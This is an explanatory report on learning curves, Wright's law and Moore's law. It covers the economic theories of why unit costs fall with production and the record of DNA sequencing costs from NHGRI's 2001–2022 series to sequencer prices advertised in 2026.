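# Learning curves and falling costs in DNA sequencing and AI hardware, and the applications they make feasible

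## What learning curves, Wright's law and Moore's law say

A learning curve plots the cost of one unit of a product against the total number of units ever made. Many manufactured goods, including aircraft, transistors and solar panels, became cheaper as their makers built more of them, so their curves slope downward. Engineers and economists use these curves to explain past falls in cost and to project future ones. They often apply them to computing hardware and to DNA sequencing (reading DNA), whose cost the US National Human Genome Research Institute has tracked since the early 2000s. The costs of both have fallen by orders of magnitude, and uses that were once far too expensive have become routine.

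Two simple hypotheses describe such falls in cost. Under Wright's law, unit cost drops by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production (all units made up to a given date) doubles. Under the generalised form of Moore's law, unit cost drops by a fixed percentage each year, whatever the amount produced. A government can bring a low price forward by buying early if Wright's law holds and production causes the fall, but not if the fall depends only on time.

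### Wright's aircraft

Theodore Wright was director of engineering at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright. In 1936 he published "Factors Affecting the Cost of Airplanes", the result of studies that he had begun in 1922, according to Colasuonno (1967), in *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*. Wright proposed that the average labour cost of all the aircraft built so far falls by a constant proportion whenever their number doubles. As a formula:

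C = a · X^−b

Here X is the number of aircraft built, a is the cost of the first one, and b, the experience exponent, sets how steeply cost falls. Taking logarithms gives log C = log a − b · log X, so a product that follows Wright's law plots as a straight line with slope −b on graph paper where equal distances represent equal multiplications on both axes.

Wright's evidence was thin by later standards. Mishina notes in *Learning by New Experiences* that one of his data sets covered fewer than 150 aircraft and the other fewer than 40. Wright also thought that the slope of the total cost curve changed at the 100th, 1,000th and 10,000th aircraft, which means he must have projected much of that curve beyond his data. He found that labour, materials and overheads all became cheaper as quantity increased. His explanations were that workers became more proficient, fewer changes disturbed them,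 the time spent setting up machines was spread over more aircraft, and better tooling let less skilled workers do the job. He did not call this a learning curve. Thompson (2012) points out in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity* that only one of Wright's explanations is unambiguously about learning, and that the rest could equally be ordinary economies of scale.

J. R. Crawford, working with aircraft data from the Second World War, later applied the rule to the labour for each successive aircraft instead of the running average. This choice barely affects the exponent, but it changes the level of the curve. If the average labour follows a · X^−b, the total is a · X^(1−b), and the next aircraft takes about (1 − b) times the average to date, or about 68% when b = 0.32.

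### From exponents to learning rates

An exponent is hard to picture, so most writers convert it into a learning rate, the percentage fall in cost per doubling of cumulative production. Doubling X multiplies cost by 2^−b, and so

learning rate = 1 − 2^−b.

For b = 0.32, 2^−0.32 is 0.80 and the learning rate is 20%. The aircraft industry called this the "eighty per cent curve". It also appears as the "minus one-third curve" in RAND's *An Airframe Production Function*, because an exponent of one third gives nearly the same result. In *Profit from the Learning Curve*, Hirschmann (1964) wrote that the fourth plane needed only 80% as much direct labour as the second. If the first plane takes 100,000 hours, the second takes 80,000, the fourth 64,000 and the eighth about 51,000. The hundredth takes about 23,000, and it takes until the two-hundredth to save another 20%. Each further 20% saving requires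 twice as many additional aircraft as the one before.

Wright's hypothesis concerned one model of aircraft in one plant. In 1966 the Boston Consulting Group extended it to whole industries and to all costs, under the name "experience curve". *The Experience Curve*, by the firm's founder, Bruce Henderson, describes how the firm compared semiconductor prices with the industry's accumulated volume. In one group of products, prices after inflation fell steadily by about 25% each time accumulated volume doubled. Henderson gave a lower figure, 10 to 15%, for labour alone. Much of the literature now uses "learning curve" and "experience curve" interchangeably.

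Henderson went too far in thinking that the effect could be found in any business and that its absence was almost a sign of mismanagement. *Wright meets Markowitz* (Way, Lafond and colleagues, 2018) cites a survey in which the vast majority of learning rates lay between 5% and 40%, but adds that minerals and fossil fuels mostly have exponents near zero. *From Sputnik to Starship* (2026) estimates that each 1% rise in the cumulative payload sent to space went with a 0.34% fall in launch cost per kilogram, which converts to a learning rate of 21%, in the middle of the survey's range.

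### Moore's two forecasts

Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor and later a co-founder of Intel, described in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965) how the cost per component depends on the number of components on a chip. Putting more components on one piece of silicon spreads the cost of the silicon and its package over more of them, but past a certain point so many chips are defective that the cost per working component rises again. At any date, therefore, some number of components gives the lowest cost per component. Moore put that number at 50 in 1965 and observed that it had roughly doubled every year. He expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970 and 65,000 by 1975. His trend line ran through five points, from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*.

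Ten years later, in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) broke the growth down into its sources to judge whether it could last. Annual doubling since the first planar transistor in 1959 amounted to a factor of about 65,000. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32, or 640 together. The remaining factor of about 100 came from cleverer circuit and device designs that wasted less of the chip's surface. Moore saw no reason for the first two trends to slow soon, but he thought better designs could add at most another factor of four. He therefore expected the doubling time to lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade.

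The 1965 article also forecast that by 1970 a component would cost a tenth as much to make. That is a fall of about 37% a year, or a halving every year and a half, while the number of components was expected to double every year. The doubling time for components is therefore not enough by itself to work out how fast costs fall.

The generalised law drops the chip altogether and keeps the exponential. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, state it as a tendency for the costs of many technologies to fall exponentially, each at its own rate:

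C(t) = C₀ · e^(−mt)

C₀ is the cost at the start, t the time in years and m the rate of decline. The halving time is ln 2 / m, or about 0.69 / m. If the cost falls by a fraction f each year, m equals −ln(1 − f), so a cost that falls 30% a year halves roughly every 1.9 years.

### Why both laws fit the same record

One might expect a long price record to reveal which law is right. Usually it cannot, for a reason that Devendra Sahal gave in 1979. Suppose that cumulative production grows exponentially at rate r, while cost falls exponentially at rate m:

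X = X₀ · e^(rt) and C = C₀ · e^(−mt)

The first equation gives t = ln(X / X₀) / r. Putting that into the second removes time from the picture:

C = C₀ · (X / X₀)^(−m/r)

This is Wright's law with exponent b = m/r. If production grew at a steady rate, a cost that depended only on the date would still trace a perfect learning curve. Conversely, if cost does follow Wright's law, steady growth in production makes it fall exponentially over time.

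Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, used 38 years of data on transistors to estimate m = 0.498 and r = 0.582, which means that cost fell by 39% a year while cumulative production rose by 79% a year. Sahal's ratio is 0.498 / 0.582 = 0.86, close to the b = 0.85 they found by fitting Wright's law directly to the same data. The table compares transistors with four other products from the paper. The ratios, learning rates and halving times were calculated for this report from the paper's estimates.

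| Product | Years of data | m | r | m/r | b, fitted directly | Learning rate | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 38 | 0.498 | 0.582 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 44% | 1.4 years |
| DRAM (computer memory) | 37 | 0.446 | 0.634 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 38% | 1.6 years |
| Hard disk drives | 19 | 0.593 | 0.608 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 47% | 1.2 years |
| Solar panels | 41 | 0.121 | 0.318 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 23% | 5.7 years |
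| Isopropyl alcohol | 9 | 0.039 | 0.023 | 1.70 | 1.68 | 69% | 18 years |

The solvent in the last row has a higher learning rate than the transistor, yet its cost fell by less than 4% a year. A learning rate measures the fall in cost per doubling of cumulative production, and the solvent's production grew so slowly that a doubling would take 30 years. Cumulative production rose by only about a fifth over the nine years on record, so the 69% learning rate is an extrapolation to a doubling that nobody observed. The starting level of cumulative production is also partly a guess, because records seldom reach back to the first unit. Lafond and colleagues had to infer earlier output by assuming that production had always grown at its later average rate.

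The match between m/r and b is close because cumulative production is a running total, which smooths out yearly fluctuations. For magnesium, the standard deviation of yearly growth was 0.63 for output but only 0.21 for cumulative output. Lafond and colleagues show that when cumulative production grows at a constant rate, even the expected forecasting errors of Wright's law and Moore's law are identical. This smoothness also makes the two laws hard to tell apart in comparisons across dozens of technologies, such as *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* by Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013).

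The two laws give different forecasts when the growth rate of production changes. If a transistor costs one dollar today and the fitted rates continue for ten years, both laws give a price of about 0.7 cents. If cumulative production instead grows at half its former rate, the generalised Moore's law still gives 0.7 cents, but Wright's law gives 8.5 cents, twelve times as much. A forecaster who expects production to keep growing as before can use either law, but someone deciding whether to expand production needs to know which one describes the cause. A good fit doesn't establish that, partly because a lower price can itself raise sales and therefore production.

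### Cost of what, and in which money

The "cost" in these laws is often a price. Manufacturers rarely publish what a unit costs them to make, so researchers use selling prices instead, which can change at a different rate. By Mishina's figures, the direct labour in each airframe of Boeing's wartime B-17 bomber fell 89%, from 142,837 hours in September 1941 to 15,316 in August 1944. The price the government paid fell only 40%: the first bomber of the B-17E version cost it $242,200, and the final B-17G, a later version, cost $144,824. Materials made up most of the cost of a complete aircraft, and the later bombers were also much better machines. Pricing strategy can also make prices diverge from costs. Some of the semiconductor prices that Henderson studied stayed flat for long periods and then fell steeply. A seller whose costs are falling can hold its price and keep the difference until a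 competitor forces a cut, and a curve drawn through those prices would show no progress and then sudden, rapid progress.

Inflation is easier to correct for. If a price falls by 10% a year in current dollars while prices in general rise by 3%, the real fall is 12.6%, and the halving time shortens from 6.6 years to 5.1. For a product whose price falls by 40% a year, the same correction makes little difference. The choice of index also matters. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (McNerney, Farmer and Trancik, 2010) divides every price by one economy-wide index, because a single index leaves the ratio between any two prices unchanged. Dividing computer prices by an index of computer prices would remove the decline being studied.

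The choice of unit can determine whether a curve rises or falls. Moore expected the most economical chip to go from 50 components in 1965 to about 1,000 in 1970, and the cost of each component to fall by nine tenths, so the cost per chip would double. Counting transistors also leaves out gains from transistors that switch faster. Price-performance, the number of operations per second that a dollar of hardware buys, includes those gains.

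DNA sequencing costs are usually given per base, which is one letter of the sequence, or per whole genome. A human genome has about 3 billion positions, and laboratories read each one many times because single readings contain errors. The average number of readings per position is called the coverage. At the usual standard of 30x, sequencing one genome requires reading about 90 billion bases. At 10x it requires a third as many, so the cost of the sequencing itself falls by two thirds even if the price per base stays the same. The cost also depends on the kind of DNA. Biotechnology analyst Rob Carlson warns in *On DNA and Transistors*, on his site synthesis.cc, that the $1,000 genome of the mid-2010s came from an instrument optimised for human DNA, and that sequencing other DNA cost more because users had to work out their own procedures and software.

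Carlson also started the practice of comparing DNA technology with computer chips. In a 2003 paper, "The Pace and Proliferation of Biological Technologies", he compared the productivity of commercial instruments for reading and writing DNA, in bases per person per day, with Moore's law, reasoning that more transistors let people get more done. *The Economist* and others named the plots "Carlson curves". Like Moore's plots, they have time on the horizontal axis. A true learning curve is hard to draw for sequencing. Lafond and colleagues had to leave sequencing out of their data set because they could find no record of how much DNA had been sequenced.

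## Theories of why costs fall as production grows

Wright's law describes a pattern without explaining it. Henderson, whose firm built its business on the experience curve, conceded in 1973 that nobody had adequately explained the mechanism, and said the same was true of gravitation. Researchers have proposed more explanations since then. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026), which covers psychology and machine learning as well as manufacturing, finds the usual derivations individually convincing but finds no common theory behind them.

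The main explanations proposed for falling industrial costs are practice, economies of scale, research, cheaper inputs and progress in other industries. Several can operate at once. One way to tell them apart is to ask what would happen to unit cost if an industry suddenly halved its yearly output.

### Practice

In the 1950s economists mostly treated technical progress as something that happens with time. In *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing* (1962, reprinted 1971), the economist Kenneth Arrow called trend projections "basically a confession of ignorance" and added that they are not policy variables, since governments cannot control the passage of time. He instead treated progress as a by-product of production.

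Geanakoplos recounts in *Arrow's "Learning by Doing" and Complexity Economics* that Arrow surveyed theories of learning and concluded that people learn by solving new problems and that repetition alone is not enough. Arrow's model therefore measures experience by cumulative investment in machines, since each new machine presents its makers with new problems. In the model, each new machine needs less labour to run than earlier ones, but it does not improve once installed.

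Arrow's model leaves out gains from practice on old equipment, although such practice would explain one of his own examples. At the Horndal ironworks in Sweden, output per hour of labour rose by about 2% a year for 15 years, or roughly 35% in all, without any new investment.

If practice is the cause, halving output slows the fall in costs but doesn't reverse it, because cumulative production can only grow. But costs can rise if experience fades. Benkard found in *Learning and Forgetting* that a commercial aircraft maker's costs did not always fall as its cumulative production rose, and that a model in which experience fades fitted much better. Suppose a firm loses a fifth of its experience each year and builds 100 aircraft a year. Its experience levels off at the equivalent of 500 aircraft, and its costs stop falling even though its cumulative production keeps rising. If it then halves its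 output, its experience shrinks and its costs rise.

### Economies of scale

A bigger plant often makes each unit more cheaply from the day it opens. A storage tank with twice the volume needs only 59% more steel for its walls, if the shape and thickness stay the same, so the steel per litre falls by 21%. This is almost exactly the saving per doubling on the "eighty per cent curve" for aircraft, but it requires no learning. The saving depends on the plant's current output, so if output halves, most of the saving disappears at once.

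When output grows steadily, the effect of learning is hard to tell apart from the effect of larger plants. Nordhaus (2009), in *The Perils of the Learning Model For Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, shows that if output has always grown at a rate g, cumulative production equals current output divided by g. At 10% growth, cumulative production is always ten times the current year's output, so the two double together. A fall in cost that comes only from larger plants will then look like learning. Thompson argues that firms and consultants based far-reaching strategies on organisational learning without enough direct evidence for it.

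Scale and learning both tend to require new equipment. Henderson observed that costs did not fall as expected in companies that held back investment because they demanded very high returns. How much of the usual fall in costs comes from capital spending is a separate question.

### Research, inputs and other industries

Deliberate spending on research lowers costs, and they keep falling even if output halves, as long as laboratories keep their budgets. In practice, research and production usually rise together, because firms pay for research out of sales and a large market spreads its cost over more units.

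Changes in input prices affect a product's cost even if its makers learn nothing. In their history of American coal-fired electricity, McNerney and colleagues separate the cost of fuel from the cost of building and running the plants. The earliest plants turned less than 3% of the energy in coal into electricity. Average efficiency rose more than tenfold over the next 80 years, then stayed at 32 to 34%. After that, the cost of fuel depended mainly on the price of coal, which has fluctuated without a long-term trend. McNerney and colleagues conclude that the price of coal limits how far the cost of the electricity can fall, however cheap the plants become.

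An input with a constant price sets a floor under a product's cost, and the learning curve flattens as the cost approaches that floor. Suppose a product costs one dollar, of which 20 cents pays for a raw material with a constant price, and the other 80 cents falls by 20% with each doubling of cumulative production. After ten doublings, the product costs 29 cents. It would cost 11 cents if the whole dollar had fallen at that rate.

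An industry benefits from another's progress when improvements by its suppliers make its inputs cheaper. Many DNA sequencing machines contain cameras, lasers and computers whose makers sell mainly to other customers, so halving the production of sequencers would hardly affect the price of those parts. Nordhaus counts such spillovers as exogenous progress, meaning cost decline that would occur however much the industry produced.

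Producers of the same thing can also learn from each other's experience, which affects whose production a learning curve should count. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) tests versions of Wright's law in which each country learns only from its own installations and one in which all countries learn from the world total, and adopts the global version. If countries learned only from their own installations, costs would probably diverge between countries whose deployment grew at different rates. If they share experience, a country that subsidises early production also lowers costs for everyone else.

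### Why each saving is harder than the last

These mechanisms explain why costs fall, but not why they follow a power law, falling by the same percentage each time cumulative production doubles. The economist John Muth offered an explanation in *Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function* (1986). He proposed that manufacturers find better methods by trying alternatives at random, so each improvement makes the next one harder to find.

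In the simplest case the first method costs 1, and each trial turns up a method whose cost is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The manufacturer adopts it only if it is cheaper. After t trials the expected cost is

c(t) = 1 / (1 + t)

The expected cost falls to half its initial value after one trial, a tenth after nine and a hundredth after ninety-nine. When the cost is a tenth of its initial value, one trial in ten lowers it, by half on average, and when it is a hundredth, only one trial in a hundred does. Each halving therefore takes about twice as many trials as the previous one, which makes the curve a power law with an exponent of 1 and a learning rate of 50%.

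Few industries improve that fast, presumably because very cheap methods are rarer than this. Suppose that the chance of beating a cost c is c^γ, where a higher γ means a harder search. After t trials the manufacturer can expect to have a method that only about one trial in t would beat. So c^γ is roughly 1/t, and

c ≈ t^(−1/γ)

With γ = 3 the exponent is one third, the value familiar from aircraft.

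Muth's theory also fits some departures from a straight line, namely a slow start, irregular progress and an eventual end to improvement. Improvement ends because the stock of possible methods is fixed. Evenson and Kislev (1976), in *A Stochastic Model of Applied Research*, had already described how that stock could grow. In their model, applied research is a search among the methods that existing knowledge permits, and basic research adds better ones. More applied research narrows the gap between practice and knowledge, but in the long run technology improves only as fast as basic knowledge does.

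A power law can also arise without random search. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* traces it to work that involves many rare situations, which is close to Arrow's view that people learn from new problems. Common faults appear in a factory's first weeks, while rare ones keep appearing for years. If all faults were equally common, each unit built would remove the same share of the remaining faults, and the curve would be exponential.

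### Designs whose parts depend on one another

Muth's manufacturer improves one thing at a time. In most products a change to one part forces changes elsewhere, and this slows improvement in a way that McNerney, Farmer and colleagues worked out in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (2009). In their model a product has a number of parts, or steps in its manufacture, each with its own cost. Every attempt to improve it goes through four steps:

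1. Pick a part at random.
2. Identify all the parts that have to change with it.
3. Draw a new cost for each of them at random.
4. Keep the changes if those parts together cost less than before. Otherwise discard them all.

Suppose a device has four parts, including a casing. Each part cost 25 cents at first and now costs 5 cents. When an engineer redesigns a part, its new cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 25 cents. If the engineer can redesign the casing alone, one attempt in five, on average, will produce a casing that costs less than 5 cents.

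If a new casing also requires a new circuit board, an attempt succeeds only when the two together cost less than the current pair's 10 cents. Only 8% of attempts succeed. A 2-cent casing with an 11-cent board fails even though the casing is much cheaper, but a 7-cent casing with a 1-cent board succeeds even though the casing is more expensive. The table applies McNerney and colleagues' formula for these odds to the same device.

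| Parts that change together | Chance of success, parts at 5 cents | Chance of success, parts at 2.5 cents | Exponent | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 8% | 2% | 0.5 | 29% |
| 3 | 3.6% | 0.45% | 0.33 | 21% |
| 4 | 1.7% | 0.11% | 0.25 | 16% |

When the parts become half as expensive, the odds fall by a factor of 2 if each part changes alone, 4 if parts change in pairs, 8 in threes and 16 in fours. In general, if d parts change together, each halving of cost takes 2^d times as many attempts as the one before, so the exponent is 1/d. Allowing for Muth's γ, it becomes

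b = 1 / (γd)

A product with more parts improves slowly for longer at first, but the number of parts doesn't matter in the long run. A designer could therefore speed up future improvement by making parts less dependent on one another.

In real designs, some parts are easier to change independently than others. A part that engineers can change alone improves quickly, even if it also belongs to a larger group of parts that are redesigned together. The long-run pace of improvement depends on the part whose smallest possible redesign involves the most other parts, because its cost eventually makes up most of the total. If a design has one such bottleneck, the total cost stays flat for long periods and then drops sharply. If it has several equally bad bottlenecks, the drops average out and the decline in cost looks smooth.

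Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Dependence of technological improvement on artifact interactions*, tested the main prediction on 27 fields of technology. They searched each field's patents for six keywords that signal interactions between parts. Fields whose patents used these keywords more often improved more slowly, as the model predicts. This supports the claim that complexity slows progress, although keyword counts are a crude measure of connectedness. Because the improvement rates are per year, the result doesn't show that production drives progress.

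The model plots cost against the number of attempts, and it yields Wright's law only if each unit produced brings about the same number of attempts. A laboratory could make the attempts without producing anything for sale. McNerney and colleagues list research spending, cumulative investment and even time as alternative measures of effort. They also acknowledge that engineers learn from earlier attempts and sometimes change which parts depend on which, neither of which the model includes.

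### How lower prices feed back into lower costs

If production does bring experience, a fall in cost can cause further falls. Lower prices raise sales, the extra production adds experience, and the experience lowers cost again. Nordhaus describes this loop with two equations. Let p be the yearly rate at which cost falls and g the yearly growth rate of output, which under steady growth is also that of cumulative production. Then

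p = h + b·g

Here h is the rate of exogenous progress and b the experience exponent. Demand, in turn, grows at

g = z + ε·p

The term z is growth that has nothing to do with price, for instance from rising incomes or population. The price elasticity of demand, ε, is the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one per cent. Nordhaus assumes that prices move in proportion to costs. Putting the second equation into the first gives p = h + bz + εb·p, and so

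p = (h + bz) / (1 − εb)

With Nordhaus's illustrative values of h = 0.01 and z = 0.04 and the aircraft exponent of 0.32, cost would fall 2.3% a year if demand did not respond to price. With an elasticity of 1, that fall adds 2.3 percentage points to demand growth, and the extra experience makes cost fall 0.73 points faster. The next round adds 0.23 points, and the total over all rounds is 3.4% a year. With an elasticity of 2, each round is 64% as large as the one before instead of 32%, and the total is 6.3%.

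| Price elasticity | Yearly rate of cost decline | Halving time | Output multiplied each year by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 30 years | 1.04 |
| 1 | 3.4% | 21 years | 1.08 |
| 2 | 6.3% | 11 years | 1.18 |
| 3 | 57% | 1.2 years | 5.8 |
| 3.1 | 285% | 3 months | about 7,000 |

The loop amplifies progress from any source. At a demand elasticity of 2, one extra percentage point of exogenous progress makes cost fall 2.8 points faster. Because exogenous progress lowers cost, it also raises production, and Nordhaus shows that a fitted learning curve therefore tends to overstate the effect of experience.

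The last two rows of the table are absurd, and the reason is the denominator. The product εb is the size of each round of feedback relative to the one before. As it nears 1 the rounds barely shrink and their sum grows without limit. With b = 0.32 it reaches 1 at an elasticity of 3.125. Beyond that point the formula gives a negative rate, as if costs were rising, but in fact the equations no longer have a steady solution. Growth keeps accelerating, and output would become infinite within a finite time. (With b = 0.25 the limit is an elasticity of 4. Nordhaus's text has the inequality the wrong way round here.)

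No real market behaves like this. Buyers run out of uses or money, new factories take years to build, and raw materials keep costs from falling below a certain level. So elasticity, the exponent or both must fall before they reach the limit. For some products, such as transistors, the limit is low. Lafond and colleagues fitted an exponent of 0.85 to transistors, which implies a limit at an elasticity of only 1.18. Either demand for transistors was not very sensitive to price over the long run, or experience accounts for less of the fall in costs than the fitted exponent suggests.

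### Moore's law as a timetable

Another account of Moore's law ties progress to a schedule set by the industry, rather than to sales as in the feedback loop. In 1992 the US Semiconductor Industry Association began bringing chipmakers and their suppliers together to write a roadmap, which set out year by year how small chip features should become and which technical problems had to be solved. Industry associations from Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan joined later in the decade, and the international roadmap continued until 2016.

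A new generation of chips needs new printing machines, chemicals and design software at about the same time, mostly from different companies. A supplier has no customers if it is ready two years early, and delays the others if it is two years late. A common timetable lets each company invest because it expects the others to be ready. In McNerney and colleagues' terms, it helps an industry change many interdependent parts together. Moore later called his law more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy, because every firm believed it would fall behind if it didn't keep to the predicted pace.

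But a shared target cannot by itself lower a cost, because somebody still has to find a better process. Moore had also published his first forecast 27 years before work on the roadmap began, although his forecasts may have served as an informal target in the meantime. The roadmap sometimes followed the industry instead of leading it. The 1994 edition scheduled chips with 180-nanometre features for 2001, and the 1997 edition moved them forward to 1999 because companies were ahead of the plan. The industry also fell short of the roadmap when it ran into physical limits. The 2001 edition projected processor clock speeds above 10 gigahertz by 2010, but the heat that faster chips give off kept most processors that year below 4 gigahertz.

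## The price record for reading and writing DNA

The best long record of what it costs to read DNA comes from the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI). From 2001 to 2022, it collected costs from the sequencing centres it funded, to plan and manage their work. By its figures, the cost of sequencing a human-sized genome fell from $95.3 million in September 2001 to $525 in May 2022, a factor of about 180,000.

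The price fell very unevenly. The halving times and yearly rates below were calculated for this report from the figures in Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand's *Technological Change Driving Scientific Questions*.

| Period | Cost at start | Cost at end | Halving time | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95.3 million | $7.15 million | 20 months | 35% |
| October 2007 to October 2011 | $7.15 million | $7,743 | 5 months | 82% |
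| October 2011 to May 2022 | $7,743 | $525 | 2.7 years | 22% |

(Anyone checking these numbers should know that Wetterstrand and LoTempio's *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve* has a per-genome table that differs from May 2016 onwards. Its rows appear to have slipped by three places, so the $562 it lists for May 2022 is really the figure for August 2021. The same chapter's table of costs per million bases has no such slip.)

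NHGRI plots its sequencing costs beside a line that halves every two years, representing Moore's law. The common claim that sequencing outpaces Moore's law depends almost entirely on the four years from 2007 to 2011, the only period when sequencing costs fell far faster than the line. In the six years before that, costs fell 13-fold while the line fell 8-fold. From October 2011 to May 2022, costs fell 15-fold while the line fell 38-fold.

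The 2.7-year halving time for the last period averages over a sudden drop between April and July 2015, when the cost fell from $4,211 to $1,363. Before that quarter the cost had been halving about every four years, and afterwards it halved about every five. Individual quarters are also noisy (the cost was $1,015 in February 2017 and $1,844 that November), so halving times over a few years depend a good deal on which quarters one picks. Carlson wrote in synthesis.cc's *Time for new cost curves* (February 2014) that prices had stopped falling steeply, and he invited readers to send anyone who still spoke of exponential decline to the data. He made an exception for some new Illumina machines whose performance nobody had yet confirmed, and those machines produced the 2015 drop.

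### Why the cost fell in steps

The NHGRI figures up to October 2007 come from Sanger sequencing, on machines that use thin glass tubes called capillaries. An enzyme copies a fragment of DNA many times, and chemically altered letters stop the copying at random points. This leaves copies of every possible length, each ending in a dyed letter. Shorter copies travel through the capillary faster, so a detector at the far end records the colours in the order of the sequence. Each capillary reads one fragment of 500 to 600 letters at a time. A human genome at 6x coverage takes at least 30 million such readings, each requiring a separate chemical reaction.

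The cost of this method fell mostly through many small improvements. Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand mention larger centres, better sample preparation, lower reagent use and better machines.

The machines that replaced capillaries read many DNA fragments at once. In the version that came to dominate, the fragments stick to a glass surface, and the machine copies each one in place until it forms a cluster bright enough for a camera to detect. The machine then washes dyed letters over the surface, one letter attaches to each growing strand, and the camera photographs all the clusters. The machine removes the dye and repeats the cycle. Each cycle adds one letter to every read, and a run can include billions of reads. If twice as many clusters fit on the same surface, the cost of reagents per letter roughly halves. Most price cuts since 2008 have come from various ways of getting more reads from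 the same amount of reagents.

The cost per million bases in the NHGRI series fell from $397 in October 2007 to $15 in April 2008. Part of this drop reflects earlier progress, because the centres had begun reporting on their new machines in 2005 but NHGRI left the results out of the series until January 2008.

The 2015 drop had a different cause, closer to an economy of scale than to a new way of reading DNA. It came from Illumina's HiSeq X Ten, a set of ten machines meant to run side by side. Wetterstrand and LoTempio attribute its gains to this parallel operation, since the chemistry had hardly changed.

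### What the NHGRI figures count

For most of the period no centre was actually sequencing human genomes at the stated cost. NHGRI recorded what the centres spent per million bases (a megabase) on whatever they were sequencing, and then calculated:

cost per genome = cost per megabase × 3,000 × coverage

The 3,000 is the approximate size of a human genome in megabases. The coverage depended on the machine. Long Sanger reads overlap enough to reconstruct a genome at 6x, while the 75-to-150-letter reads from early Illumina machines required 30x. (NHGRI used 10x for an intermediate type of machine for one quarter, in January 2008.) The formula gives $7.15 million ($397 × 3,000 × 6) for October 2007 and $1.35 million ($15 × 3,000 × 30) for April 2008.

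Because coverage changed, the graph understates the fall in the price of raw sequence. From October 2007 to October 2011, the cost of a genome fell about 920-fold, but the cost per base fell about 4,600-fold, with a halving time of just under four months. Researchers who only needed to count short fragments, for instance to measure which genes are active, benefited from the larger drop.

Human DNA did not make up most of the centres' output until 2009. The dog genome, which is about as large as the human one, provides a check on an earlier estimate. NHGRI put the cost of a human-sized genome at $13.8 million in October 2005, while the dog genome published that year cost about $30 million. Much of the difference is probably because the dog project took years, and much of its data was produced when prices were higher.

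The figures cover staff, reagents, overheads, machines written off over three years, initial data processing and submission of the data to a public database. They leave out quality control, development of new methods, management of individual projects, computing equipment and all later analysis. That analysis includes finding where a person's DNA differs from the reference and working out what the differences mean, so a useful medical result costs more than the graph shows. Before 2004 the centres' reports also included the cost of developing technology and software. Unless NHGRI adjusted those early figures, the change of definition may explain some of the halving in cost between October 2003 and April 2004.

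From 2008, the estimates in the series are also based on matching a new person's short reads to an existing reference genome. Wetterstrand and LoTempio write that "the $1000 genome is really the $1000 alignment." Assembling a genome without a reference requires more data, as do some medical uses. For example, a laboratory may sequence a tumour at more than 90x coverage to find mutations.

The usual comparison with the Human Genome Project is misleading because the project's $2.7 billion (in 1991 dollars) also paid for mapping, new technology and the genomes of several other species. The draft human sequence cost about $300 million worldwide, and finishing it cost another $150 million. The price series is not adjusted for inflation (Our World in Data, *Cost per billion pairs of DNA sequencing*, 2025), and adjusting it would make the fall somewhat larger.

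### Prices in late 2026

NHGRI's series has no successor. NHGRI's work has spread over many research groups, and different machines now produce such different data that Wetterstrand and LoTempio doubt a single curve will ever cover them again. The evidence since 2022 consists mainly of manufacturers' own prices, which cover much less than NHGRI's figure did. Illumina advertises a $200 genome on its NovaSeq X, but Illumina's *Broader, deeper sequencing with the NovaSeq X Series* states in a footnote that this is the list price of the sequencing consumables alone, on the largest flow cell (the glass chamber that holds the DNA). It excludes staff, the machine, overheads and sample preparation. The drop from NHGRI's $525 in May 2022 to Illumina's $200 later that year is therefore mostly due to a change in which costs are included.

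Manufacturers usually assume that sequencing a genome at 30x takes about 100 billion bases (100 gigabases), slightly more than the theoretical 90 gigabases. The batch sizes in the table are this report's calculations from that figure, except for Roche's, which the company states.

| Machine | Advertised reagent cost per genome at 30x | Genomes in one full batch |
|---|---|---|
| Illumina NovaSeq X | $200 | about 75 |
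| Roche Axelios 1 | $150 | 16 |
| Element VITARI | $100 | 15 |
| Ultima UG 100 | $80 | 30 to 36 |
| Ultima UG200 | $60 | about 60 |

Ultima Genomics, a Californian company, replaced the flow cell with an open silicon wafer of the kind chipmakers use. The wafer spins to spread the reagents across it and passes under fixed cameras. In February 2025 Ultima Genomics (2025) cut its price by 20%, to 24 cents per million reads, and advertised an $80 genome on the UG 100. A year later it announced the UG200 series. The new version uses smaller beads to hold the DNA, so the same wafer can fit 20 billion reads, about twice as many as before, according to *Ultima Genomics Solaris 2.0* (2026) on the industry blog Omics! Omics!. In October Ultima Genomics (2026) launched the denser wafer, advertising a $60 genome.

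Element Biosciences (2026) took a similar route with VITARI, a benchtop machine it announced in February 2026 and planned to ship in the second half of the year. According to *Element Previews High-Throughput VITARI* (Omics! Omics!, 2026), better optics let the camera capture a larger area in finer detail, so the clusters can be smaller and closer together. Sequencing on it costs $1 per gigabase.

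Roche's machine uses another method, which the company calls sequencing by expansion. A nanopore sequencer pulls a strand of DNA through a tiny hole and measures how each letter disturbs an electric current, but neighbouring letters are so close that their signals blur. Roche first converts the DNA into a longer substitute molecule whose letters are easier to tell apart. The company launched the machine in June 2026 (Roche, 2026), and by the end of September the Spanish national sequencing centre CNAG (2026) had installed one in Barcelona. Each four-hour run costs $2,400 if the sensor chip is used 20 times (Omics! Omics!, *Roche Axelios1 Run Pricing*, 2026). Roche has not disclosed the price of the chip.

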